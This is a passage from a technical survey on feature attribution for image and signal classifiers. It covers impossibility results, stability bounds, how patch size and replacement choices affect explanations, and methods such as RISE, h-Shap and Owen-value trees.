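*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any scores could describe a function, whatever method produced them. It studies self-attributing networks, which predict by adding up contributions from groups of features, so the contributions are the explanation. The test removes every possible set of features in turn and compares the actual change in the output with the total score of the groups disrupted by the removal. The deletion error is the sum of the absolute differences. The insertion error is similar, but features are added to a blank input, and a group's score counts only when the whole group is present.

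The earlier product of two features is enough to show the problem. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1, so the scores $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ should each be 1, and so should their sum. No two numbers meet all three conditions, and the triangle inequality shows how far they must miss:

$$|1-\alpha_1| + |1-\alpha_2| + |1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2| \ge 1.$$

The general proof does the same for $d$ features and all $2^d$ subsets. Finding the best scores is a linear programme, a minimization with linear conditions, and any valid solution to its dual problem gives a lower bound on the error. You et al. prove such a bound on the deletion error for the product of any number of features. A single product is easy for insertion, since scores of zero are wrong only when every feature is present. The insertion theorem therefore uses two overlapping products, one over the features in $S_1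 \cup S_2$ and one over those in $S_2 \cup S_3$, where $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are of equal size. You et al. describe these as functions of correlated features, although the theorems concern features that are multiplied together and assume nothing about how the data are distributed.

They also computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features and conjectured that the errors grow exponentially. Perfect feature scores are impossible for these functions, but the total error is a poor guide to how misleading the scores are in a typical test, because the number of tests also doubles with each added feature. For the single product, their fitted curve gives a total deletion error of about 185,000 at 20 features, spread over roughly a million subsets, or 0.18 per test. This average shrinks as features are added, because giving each feature a score of $2/d$ keeps it to about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$. For the two overlapping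 products, setting every score to zero gives a total insertion error of only $2^{1+d/3}$, which is 128 over 262,144 subsets at 18 features.

Groups can remove the error completely. You et al. prove that for a polynomial with $m$ terms, $m$ groups are enough. Each group contains exactly the features in one term, and its score is the value of that term. A term contributes to the output only when all its features are present, so the scores match every insertion and deletion test. In the notation above, the groups are the sets $T$ with a nonzero $m(T)$.

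This result is much weaker for fixed patches. The two overlapping products require groups that share $S_2$, but patches on a grid cannot share pixels. Patches can even do worse than single features. For the model $x_1 + x_2$, separate scores of 1 and 1 are perfect. If both features form one patch, inserting either alone raises the output by 1 without completing the patch, so the insertion error is at least 2 whatever the patch's score. A fairer test would insert and delete only whole patches. Patch scores would then fit perfectly if no interaction crossed a patch border, but the test would not reveal evidence that cancels within a patch.

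You et al. conclude that rigid groups are unlikely to match the interactions in real data, and their network learns its groups instead. An attention module forms up to 20 groups per input, each containing 20% of the features, and the groups can overlap. For photographs, the features are fixed patches, so a learned group can join distant parts of an object but cannot divide a patch that contains two different things.

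### Small changes that patch scores cannot predict

A score compares the input with a stand-in, but users often infer more from it. They may assume, for instance, that a high-scoring pixel's brightness matters. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for a broad class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

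The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the scores add up to the output minus its average over the stand-ins. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that some stand-ins lie outside the small neighbourhood of interest, and that the model could be any function from a rich class that includes piecewise linear ones, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. A user must decide from the scores alone which of two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input is true. In the worst case, the probability of accepting the first description when it is true and the probability of rejecting it when the second is true sum to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

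The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the stand-in is 0.5. If two models both output 1 at 0.8 and 0 at 0.5, a complete method gives the pixel a score of 1 for both, even if one model is flat around 0.8 and the other rises steeply there. The general proof fixes any behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function's slope farther away to produce any chosen score.

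Grouping does not avoid the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to any set of features, using models that are sums of one-feature functions. These models have no interactions, so the summed score, the patch Shapley value and the occlusion score are all equal. Two models with identical pixel scores must therefore have identical patch scores, which contain even less information than the pixel scores. Patch occlusion also fails on this construction, although occlusion is not complete in general and the theorem does not formally cover it.

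In experiments on three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler gradient methods all performed close to guessing when predicting the effect of small changes to single pixels. Computing exact SHAP scores for each pixel would have taken too long, so they used software that removes groups of pixels. SHAP may have failed partly because scores based on groups were tested against the behaviour of single pixels.

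Despite the theorem, an occlusion score still gives the exact change in the output when the stand-in replaces the patch, because it is defined as that change. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

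### Stability under small changes to the input

A related question is how much the scores themselves change when the input changes slightly. Lin and colleagues assume that the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the input by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $L\varepsilon$ for some constant $L$. If the stand-ins are fixed values or samples from the data at large, the distance between the old and new lists of scores is at most

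$$2L\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$$

for both occlusion and Shapley values. They prove a similar bound for changes to the model, with the largest difference between the two models' outputs in place of $L\varepsilon$.

In the proof, each $v(S)$ can change by at most $L\varepsilon$. Every score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most $2L\varepsilon$. Combining the $d$ scores into one distance multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{d}$. The same argument holds for non-overlapping patches, with the number of patches $m$ in place of $d$. For the 224-pixel photograph, 16-pixel patches lower the bound from $448L\varepsilon$ to $28L\varepsilon$, a factor of 16, which is the side length of a patch in pixels.

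The overall bound is lower only because there are fewer scores. The bound for each score is still $2L\varepsilon$, so no individual score becomes more stable. If software colours all 256 pixels of each patch with the patch's score and measures the distance between the resulting heatmaps pixel by pixel, the overall bound goes back up to $448L\varepsilon$.

Scoring patches directly has a small advantage over adding up pixel scores. For three features with patches {1, 2} and {3}, the absolute values of the weights in the summed score of {1, 2} total 8/3, compared with 2 for the patch Shapley value. If each output can change by at most a fixed amount, the largest possible change in the summed score is therefore a third larger than in the patch score.

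Sampling replacement pixels that are likely given the rest of the image adds another term to the bound, because a small change to the visible pixels also changes the replacements. This term can be large when features nearly determine each other, as neighbouring pixels often do. Lin and colleagues point out that grouping may reduce it, since the method then fills in only whole patches and never a single pixel surrounded by its neighbours. They call their bounds conservative because the bounds rely on the fastest rate at which the output can change anywhere. Stable scores also need not be faithful, since a method that gave every patch a score of zero would be perfectly stable.

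## Experiments that vary the patch size

Nobody can list the interaction terms for a real photograph, so researchers need experiments to measure how much patch size changes an explanation. The clearest experiments use artificial inputs, because whoever builds an input knows where the evidence is.

### Simulated machine faults

Chen and colleagues built their simulated vibration signals from trains of decaying pulses, with as much noise as signal. One component, which vibrates at 1.5 kHz, occurs in every signal and so cannot distinguish the classes. Signals with Fault 1 also contain a component that vibrates at 2.5 kHz and repeats 100 times a second. Signals with Fault 2 contain one that vibrates at 3.5 kHz and repeats 125 times a second, and healthy signals contain one whose frequencies vary at random. A neural network trained on 70% of the 15,000 signals classified 99.98% of the rest correctly.

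A good explanation of a Fault 2 prediction should therefore attribute it to the presence of the 3.5 kHz component and the absence of the 2.5 kHz component, and not to the shared component. The simulation does not fully determine the right explanation, since the network might reach this accuracy using only some of the components, but it narrows the possibilities far more than a real recording would.

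The researchers computed SHEP scores with five patch sizes. The table lists the sizes for the ordinary spectrum, which shows how strongly a signal vibrates at each frequency, and for the envelope spectrum, which shows how often its pulses repeat. Because each signal lasts 0.2 seconds, neighbouring points in either spectrum are 5 Hz apart.

| Patch level | Ordinary spectrum: points per patch | Width (Hz) | Envelope spectrum: points per patch | Width (Hz) |
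|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 120 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 | 16 | 80 |

The maps for a Fault 2 signal highlighted the right components at every level. The two contributions were distinguishable at level 3 but merged at level 5, so Chen and colleagues advise against very large patches. They conclude that patch size affects how fine-grained an explanation is but not whether it is correct.

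They do not say in which spectrum the merging occurs, but the widths suggest that it is most likely in the envelope spectrum. In the ordinary spectrum, the two fault components are 1,000 Hz apart, more than four times the width of the largest patch. In the envelope spectrum, their repetition rates are only 25 Hz apart. The 20 Hz patches at level 3 keep them separate, but a single 80 Hz patch at level 5 can hold both. An engineer who wants to distinguish these faults could therefore use much larger patches in the ordinary spectrum than in the envelope spectrum.

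Chen and colleagues also measured how closely SHEP's scores matched SHAP's, in the simulation and on real recordings of bearings and gearboxes. The match generally improved as the patches grew, because SHEP is exact for any interaction that touches at most two patches, and merging patches reduces the number that an interaction touches. SHEP is therefore a better substitute for SHAP when patches are large, but the closer match is not evidence that either method describes the network better.

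### A tennis ball on a black background

In an even simpler test in 2020, Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on two black images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the ball was the only possible evidence for the label "tennis ball". The ball was 19 pixels wide in one image and 84 in the other. They then slid their five sizes of square patch, from 5 to 53 pixels a side, over both images and recorded how much the classifier's output fell.

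For the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank maps. A 29-pixel patch can hide about 15% of the ball, and the classifier still recognized the ball from the rest. A 41-pixel patch can hide about 30%, and hiding that much lowered the output. This is the redundancy problem from the earlier maximum example.

For the small ball, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball. Geometry explains most of this growth. The method records each score at the centre of the patch, and a patch of side $p$ overlaps a ball of width $b$ at $p + b - 1$ positions along a line through the ball's centre. If any overlap lowers the output, the 19-pixel ball looks 23 pixels wide with a 5-pixel patch and 71 pixels wide with a 53-pixel patch. The actual highlighted areas may be narrower, because covering only the edge of the ball may not change the output, but they still widen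 as $p$ increases.

No single patch size suited both balls. Patches large enough to detect the 84-pixel ball greatly exaggerated the 19-pixel one. With a real photograph, the user also doesn't know in advance how large the evidence is.

### Why the two tests disagree

The tennis-ball result contradicts the claim that patch size does not affect correctness if a "correct" map is one that shows which parts of the input the model relies on. The map is blank, so anyone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the ball. A score of 0 for a 29-pixel patch is still the correct result of the test, because hiding those pixels leaves the prediction unchanged.

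The vibration simulation was unlikely to reveal this problem. A regularly repeating pulse concentrates its energy in narrow lines of the spectrum, so even the smallest patch, 15 Hz wide, could remove a whole line. By contrast, the smallest patch in the tennis-ball test covered less than half a percent of the large ball. Bansal and colleagues also used occlusion, while half of a SHEP score comes from adding the patch to an otherwise empty input, which can detect evidence that is redundant in the full input.

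At the other end of the range, scores in the simulation did not cancel, because the presence of one component and the absence of the other both supported the Fault 2 prediction. A patch that contained both therefore still had a high positive score. If one had counted against the prediction, the merged score could have been close to zero, as in the earlier example of $5x_1 - 5x_2$.

A narrower version of Chen and colleagues' claim is well supported: enlarging patches does no more than blur the explanation if the smallest patches are already large enough to remove a meaningful piece of evidence and the largest do not combine evidence for and against the prediction. Their simulation met both conditions, but a user who does not know what the model relies on cannot easily check whether they hold.

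### Sweeps on photographs

Bansal and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. They explained the predictions of four classifiers: GoogLeNet (2014), ResNet-50 (2015), and a version of each trained to withstand small adversarial changes to pixels. All four classified every photograph correctly.

They first compared the maps directly, using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 when two maps are identical. The average similarity between maps made with 29-pixel patches and those made with the other four sizes was 0.62 on GoogLeNet and 0.82 on ResNet-50. Changing a 53-pixel patch by one pixel in either direction had a much smaller effect, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.96.

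The researchers also scored each map in three ways. Localization error measures how badly the map locates the main object. The insertion score is higher when adding the highest-scored pixels to a blank image quickly restores the prediction, and the deletion score is lower when removing those pixels from the photograph quickly destroys the prediction. In the table, the figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation across patch sizes, calculated for each image and then averaged over all the images.

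| Classifier | Patch sides (pixels) | Localization error | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 5 to 53 | 0.339 ± 0.219 | 0.408 ± 0.135 | 0.146 ± 0.060 |
| GoogLeNet | 52 to 54 | 0.352 ± 0.093 | 0.506 ± 0.021 | 0.162 ± 0.013 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 to 53 | 0.416 ± 0.283 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |
| ResNet-50 | 52 to 54 | 0.465 ± 0.118 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |

A one-pixel change has a surprisingly large effect on localization. Bansal and colleagues describe the standard deviation as about 10% of the mean error, but their figures show that it is about 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the mean. If each photograph counts as either localized or not, as is usual for this measure, the result changed for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the photographs. The heatmaps barely changed, so many of these photographs were probably close to the threshold. Some of the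 instability may come from turning a heatmap into a yes-or-no result.

Patches of about 53 pixels had better insertion scores than the average over the whole range, but worse deletion scores. One guess is that large patches produce broad highlighted areas, so the first pixels added show a recognizable part of the object, while smaller patches can pick out details whose removal quickly damages the prediction. The table shows that choosing the patch size by insertion score could give a different answer from choosing it by deletion score.

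No patch size worked for some photographs. In one, a white fence filled much of the frame, and even a 53-pixel patch barely changed the output because so much of the fence remained visible. Training the classifiers to resist adversarial changes did not reliably make the maps less sensitive to patch size. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these classifiers resist changes to individual pixels but not to whole patches.

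### How much the number of superpixels matters

Bansal and colleagues also compared the effects of two LIME settings, the random seed and the number of superpixels, which determines their average size. Changing the number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation in insertion scores as changing the seed.

This ratio overstates the difference for a user with one photograph. The researchers averaged the insertion score over all 1,735 photographs at each setting, then measured how much the averages varied. Averaging largely cancels random differences between seeds, shrinking them by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42, if they are independent from one photograph to the next. It does not cancel the effect of the number of superpixels in the same way when that effect changes most photographs' scores in the same direction. Dividing 130.5 by 42 gives a ratio of about 3 for one photograph.

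The seed therefore matters more for a single explanation than it appears from the headline figure. For ResNet-50, one photograph's insertion score had an average standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds, compared with a mean score of 0.722. A user can reduce that noise by making more altered copies, but this cannot correct an unsuitable number of superpixels.

Intermediate superpixel settings also seemed to work best when LIME, Kernel SHAP and superpixel occlusion were tuned on ImageNet and COCO photographs. Insertion and deletion scores were good for settings between about 40 and 80. The preferred values were 75 for ImageNet and 58 for COCO, so the best setting differs even between two collections of everyday photographs.

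### Windows chosen by eye

Other early comparisons relied on how the maps looked. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, varied the window size on a photograph of an elephant. Removing single pixels clearly highlighted the animal's outline. The version published in 2017 used the 10-pixel window described earlier.

The outlines probably reflect the method as much as the classifier. Pixels inside uniform grey skin are easy to predict from their neighbours, so they score low, like the pixel of blue sky in the earlier example. Pixels at the edge of the elephant are harder to predict, so replacing them changes the image more. A single-pixel map made this way tends to show edges even if the classifier relies equally on the skin inside them.

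Zintgraf and colleagues note that the coarse maps are not simply averages of the fine ones. The theory in the previous section predicts this. Blurring a single-pixel map therefore cannot reproduce the result of a larger window.

In *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a similar method, with a neural network generating the replacement pixels. They explained predictions of VGG19, a 2014 classifier, and chose patches of 8 by 8 pixels because the maps were easy to understand. In a photograph of a dowitcher, a long-billed wading bird, larger patches made it clearer that the classifier relied on the beak and face. But the most attractive size varied between images, so they advise trying several sizes according to the size of the object.

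These comparisons are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the researchers had no independent way to know what the classifier relied on. The patch sizes were also chosen from only a few images, partly because the computation was slow. With a 10-pixel window, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues took 20 minutes per image on AlexNet and 70 on a version of VGG. The results show how a map's appearance changes with patch size, but they give no particular reason to use 8 or 10 pixels on other models or at other image resolutions.

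### Newer models

More recent experiments cover models that combine images with text or sound. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) explains Grounding DINO, a 2023 model that finds objects in a photograph from a written description. The method divides the photograph into regions and ranks them by repeatedly choosing the one that contributes most to the detection. Using more regions raised the insertion score for both correct detections and misclassified objects. It also made it easier to find a set of regions that corrected a mistake, but the running time increased rapidly.

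Higher insertion scores are partly expected here, because the search chooses regions by how well they support the detection when shown on their own, which is close to what the insertion score measures. If each coarse region is cut into smaller ones, a search can still add all the pieces of a coarse region in succession, but it can also leave out the useless ones. Finer regions therefore give the search more ways to score well. The experiment shows that finer regions help this search find small sets of pixels that support a detection, but this does not establish that finer scores are more faithful in general.

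*Less is More* (2025) applies a related search to sound. It divides a spectrogram, an image of sound with time and frequency as its axes, into a grid of 64 or 100 patches. The table shows results for ImageBind and LanguageBind, two 2023 models that handle several kinds of input.

| Model | Patches | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Model queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
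| ImageBind | 64 | 0.0425 | 0.4164 | 2,660 | 29 |
| ImageBind | 100 | 0.0329 | 0.3899 | 5,960 | 67 |
| LanguageBind | 64 | 0.0806 | 0.5362 | 2,660 | 103 |
| LanguageBind | 100 | 0.0458 | 0.5172 | 5,960 | 276 |

The finer grid improved deletion by 23% on ImageBind and 43% on LanguageBind, but reduced insertion by 6% and 4%. In the photograph sweep, the 53-pixel patches had instead improved insertion and worsened deletion. Two grids are too few to establish a general rule, and their boundaries also differ, since 10 rows do not subdivide 8. Still, insertion fell even though the search had more patches to choose from. A search that adds one patch at a time can miss combinations that only work together, and smaller patches are more likely to split such a combination.

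The number of queries also rises faster than for occlusion. Increasing the number of patches by 56%, from 64 to 100, raised the number of queries by 124%. At each step the search tests many of the remaining patches, so the total number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of patches.

Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) used nested shapes instead of square patches. Their method sorts the shapes into levels by size. On 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 satellite images, reducing the number of levels from 8 to 4 caused a severe drop in insertion scores. They also varied how many shapes the method keeps for scoring. Discarding most of them reduced the running time to 1.86 seconds but worsened the deletion score, while keeping nearly all of them took 7.59 seconds and improved the insertion score only slightly. These times include computing the insertion and deletion curves. The results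 suggest that beyond some point, adding more units takes more time but brings little benefit, though that point depends on the images and on the method that forms the shapes.

In the newer results, finer division improved insertion scores on Grounding DINO and with the nested shapes but lowered them on both sound models, so overall the results do not favour the smallest possible patches. The studies are hard to compare because they changed the search method, the type of input and the shape of the units as well as the number of units. A controlled comparison would apply one method to several current models and change only the patch size.

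### How patch size interacts with the replacement

Part of the effect of patch size comes from what replaces the patch. When a method predicts the replacement from the surrounding image, the contents of a larger patch are harder to predict. A simple calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Take a long row of pixels with normally distributed brightness, in which adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95 and the correlation between two pixels $h$ steps apart is $r = 0.95^h$. If the nearest visible pixels on both sides are $h$ steps from the middle of a gap, the share of the middle pixel's variance that remains uncertain is

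$$\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

The share is 5% for a gap of one pixel, 25% for a gap of 9 and 65% for a gap of 29. A real photograph also has visible pixels above and below the gap, so the numbers would be different, but the replacement could still differ more from the original in a larger patch.

The amount of surrounding image that the method uses also matters. In their comparison of window sizes, Zintgraf and colleagues predicted the contents of each window from a border only 2 pixels wide on each side. A one-pixel window therefore had 24 visible pixels to predict one hidden pixel, while a window 10 pixels wide had 96 to predict 100. Larger windows removed more pixels and replaced them with less reliable guesses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Yi and colleagues avoided this by making the surrounding square three times as wide as the patch, which gives 8 visible pixels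 for every hidden one at any patch size (512 for 64 at their usual size).

A fixed replacement such as grey has the opposite weakness. The classifier may react to the grey square itself, as in the earlier example of the dog's face, and a large square changes the photograph far more than a single grey pixel does. Yi and colleagues point out that a classifier's confidence can fall simply because an image looks unnatural. To separate the two effects, let $\bar f$ be the average output when realistic content replaces the patch. The occlusion score with a grey patch is then

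$$f(x) - f(x_{\text{grey}}) = \bigl[f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr] + \bigl[\bar f - f(x_{\text{grey}})\bigr].$$

The difference in the first bracket comes from losing the patch's contents, and the difference in the second comes from the grey square. Both can change as the patch grows, so a larger patch can score higher without containing more evidence.

Unnatural replacements can reverse the order of the scores. Yi and colleagues used a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, that VGG19 classified correctly with a probability of 0.44. Filling part of the bird with random values from the normal distribution that Zintgraf and colleagues had used reduced the probability to 0.19, but filling part of the background in the same way reduced it further, to 0.16. With more realistic pixels from Yi and colleagues' neural network, changing the background had little effect, and the map concentrated on the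 bird.

Another solution is to measure the damage done by the replacement and subtract it. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Painting an area black would create a dark region that the model might mistake for anatomy. The method therefore fills the area with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image and does the same to a control region of equal area. With $f_0$ for the original output, $f_G$ for the output after replacing the area of interest and $f_C$ for the output after replacing the control, the corrected effect is

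$$|f_G - f_0| - |f_C - f_0|.$$

If the two replaced regions in the ptarmigan photograph were equal in area, the effect would be 0.25 for part of the bird and 0.28 for part of the background. The corrected effect would be 0.25 − 0.28 = −0.03, so the test would provide no evidence that the bird mattered more than the background. Without the background control, the drop from 0.44 to 0.19 after replacing part of the bird looks like strong evidence that it did.

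The same correction would make comparisons between patch sizes fairer, because each size would have a control with an equally large replacement. The correction is difficult to apply to photographs because the control must not contain evidence that the model uses, and nobody knows in advance which regions are free of it. Larger patches also leave fewer places for a control. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has room for 195 other patches on a 16-pixel grid, but only 15 on a 56-pixel grid, and several of those may contain parts of the same object.

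## Patch boundaries and patches that adapt to the input

The experiments so far changed the size of the patches. Better-placed borders can also improve an explanation without increasing the number of patches, and so the number of model runs. A border that follows the outline of a dog keeps the grass out of the dog's patch, so evidence for and against the prediction is less likely to cancel. Such borders take little computation to find, because an algorithm like SLIC works from the pixels without running the model. Other methods start with large patches and split only the ones that matter, so they use the extra runs where detail is useful.

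### Superpixels and grids at equal cost

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 versions of patch attribution on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They explained three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Every version used about 49 patches, either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC superpixels. The versions also differed in which patches they removed together, how many altered copies of each photograph they ran and which formula turned the outputs into scores. The comparison took almost a billion model runs.

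To rate a map, they hid the photograph in ten steps, once starting with the lowest-scored pixels and once with the highest-scored. The rating is the average class probability in the first test minus the average in the second, in percentage points. The table averages this rating over the four formulas used by LIME, SHAP, RISE (explained below) and prediction difference analysis, which measures the average drop in the output when a patch is missing.

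| Patches | One score per patch | A score for every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| SLIC superpixels | 17.5 | 18.2 |

Superpixels raised the rating by 2.4 points without any extra model runs. With randomly chosen removals and the RISE formula, going from 400 altered copies to several thousand raised it by 2.7 points. Better borders therefore helped roughly as much as ten times the computation. Pihlgren and Främling did not vary the number of patches, however, so we can't tell how many more squares a grid would need to match the superpixels' rating.

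The choice of formula made less difference. Within each cell of the table, the best and worst of the four formulas are only 0.9 to 1.3 points apart. The mathematics explains part of this agreement. If each patch stays visible half the time and LIME weights all copies equally, as it did here, then with enough copies LIME, RISE and prediction difference analysis all rank the patches by their Banzhaf values. The rating depends only on the ranking, so the ratings of these three formulas converge too.

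They do not converge with few copies. With 50 random copies, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8, while the other two formulas scored 16.0. A regression on 49 patches has 50 unknowns, counting the constant, so 50 copies leave none to average out the noise. In the earlier variance formula, $T - m$ is then 1, compared with 351 for 400 copies. With only about one run per patch, it is better to avoid the regression formulas or use fewer patches.

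### Smooth masks and scores for single pixels

The right-hand column of the table comes from masks that fade from the centre of the patch outward. A pixel at the centre of a removed patch turns almost completely into the stand-in colour, a pixel near the border changes partly, and a pixel just outside changes slightly. Each pixel then gets an average of the patch scores, weighted by how strongly each patch's mask changed that pixel. A pixel on the border between a patch that scores 0.4 and one that scores 0 gets about 0.2.

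This raised the rating by 1.9 points for the grid and 0.7 for superpixels. But the masks never moved, so the pixel map only interpolates the same 49 scores and cannot locate anything inside a patch. The improvement may come from averaging out noise between neighbours. Superpixels probably gained less because their borders already follow edges in the image, and fading the masks blurs those borders.

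Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, obtain finer detail by moving the masks. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) makes each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a small grid, such as 7 by 7, and set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability $p$ or to 0 (remove).
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, with smooth transitions between cells.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the photograph at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.

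The model then runs on the photograph $I$ multiplied by each of $N$ masks $M_i$. The score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

Apart from the smoothing, this is the average output over the copies in which the pixel is visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. Even a pixel that the model ignores gets the average output as its score, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

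Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because removing pixels independently can cause large, erratic changes in the output, and because it allows $2^{50{,}176}$ different masks on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. A 7 by 7 grid allows $2^{49}$ before shifting.

The random offsets let RISE give different scores to two pixels less than a cell apart, but this finer detail requires extra runs. Suppose two pixels are 8 apart in the same row, and the cells are hard-edged and 32 pixels wide. The pixels fall in the same cell three times out of four. When they fall in different cells and $p$ is ½, both cells have the same state half the time. The two pixels therefore have different states in only one mask in eight, or about 500 out of 4,000. RISE's original evaluation used 4,000 masks on VGG-16 and 8,000 on ResNet-50, whereas occlusion with 49 patches takes 50 runs.

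### Splitting only the regions that matter

If a large area contains nothing that the model uses, there is no point in testing its parts. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, build a method called h-Shap on this idea:

1. Divide the image into quadrants and calculate their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs, one for each subset of four.
2. Discard every quadrant whose score does not exceed a threshold.
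3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant removed.
4. Stop at a chosen minimum size and give every surviving region an equal share of a total of 1.

Let $\gamma$ be the number of parts in each split, $n$ the number of smallest regions in the whole image and $k$ the number that survive. Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap needs at most

$$2^{\gamma}\, k \log_{\gamma} n$$

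runs. Each split takes $2^\gamma$ runs, and at most $\log_\gamma n$ splits lead to any one region. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 squares of 16 by 16, so four levels of splitting are enough. If one square contains all the evidence, h-Shap finds it in 64 runs, compared with 257 for occlusion. If every square matters, it has to make 85 splits, or 1,360 runs. That is still fewer than the 5,140 runs of ten-pass permutation sampling, although occlusion would be cheaper.

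The scores are exact under the assumption, taken from multiple instance learning, that a label applies to a collection if at least one member has the property. A blood smear counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. In the earlier example of a classifier that looks for any one of 100 sky pixels, h-Shap with single-pixel regions would find all 100 and give each its correct Shapley value of 0.01. Teneggi and colleagues report that, on synthetic images, medical images and photographs, h-Shap was faster and more accurate than the methods they compared it with.

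Outside this setting, the first splits can permanently lose evidence. In the model $5x_1 - 5x_2$, a quadrant that contains both features scores 0, so h-Shap discards it and never tests the features separately. Evidence that crosses a border causes a different failure. Suppose a model recognizes a face only when both halves are present, and the face straddles the centre line of the image. The left and right halves of the image each score ½ at first. But when h-Shap then divides either half, it removes the other, so every part scores 0 and the search finds nothing.

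*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses coarse regions without discarding anything permanently. Its method, CoPAIR, clusters 64 small regions into a few coarse groups, runs the model on each group alone, and then tests pairs of the best groups. Testing pairs can find a face split between two groups if both groups are shortlisted. CoPAIR then ranks the small regions inside the winning groups, keeps the shortest list that preserves 80% of the groups' score, and returns the rest to an ordinary search over small regions.

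Gu and colleagues argue that small regions can split up evidence, while coarse groups mix parts of an object with background. If the user needs only a short list of important regions, they recommend skipping the coarse stage. A second method, TRACE, samples sets of exactly $k$ small regions and gradually shifts its sampling towards the regions in the best sets. They tested it on wrong answers from two models that answer questions about images. A single mask chosen by TRACE corrected 94% of the errors in one model and 96% in the other.

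### Owen values on a tree of regions

The Owen value also avoids the problem at borders, but takes more computation, because it tests each part both with and without its neighbours. Like the Shapley value, it gives each feature an average contribution, but each other group is included or left out as a whole. Suppose six features form the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Shapley value of feature 1 averages over all 32 subsets of the other five features. The Owen value uses only eight, because 3, 4 and 5 always appear together.

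The groups can themselves contain groups, which gives a tree. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation for a tree in which every region $T$ splits into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. With $Q$ for the regions already visible elsewhere and $i$ for a pixel in $T_1$,

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

The method scores $T_1$ once with its sibling visible and once with its sibling hidden, then averages the two scores. Where splitting stops, it divides the region's contribution, $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)$, equally among the region's pixels. In the face example, the method also tests the left half while the right half is visible, so the evidence does not disappear.

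The price is that each split doubles the number of situations in which the method has to test a region. Rashid and colleagues prove that a balanced tree with $d$ levels of splits takes on the order of $4^d$ runs. Their recurrence, $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$ with $a(0) = 0$, gives

$$a(d) = \tfrac23\,(4^d - 1),$$

plus two runs for the full and empty images. (The formula printed in their appendix has $d-1$ in place of $d$, which would mean that the first split is free.) Since $d$ levels produce $m = 2^d$ regions, the cost grows with the square of the number of regions. The documentation for SHAP's *Exact explainer* gives the same quadratic growth for Owen values on a balanced tree. Sixteen regions take 172 runs, instead of 65,536 for exact Shapley values. But 256 regions take 43,692, far more than sampling would, so in practice the software works within a budget of runs and keeps splitting the region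 with the highest total score.

Even with a budget, deep splits take many runs. Following a single chain of regions through nine splits, and testing each region in every situation, takes 1,022 runs. If each split halves a rectangle, as in SHAP's partition explainer, the last region on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has about 98 pixels, roughly a 10-by-10 square. If the tree happens to isolate the object after four splits, finding it takes only 30 runs.

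ShapBPT tries to make the useful regions appear early by building the tree from the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the lowest value of

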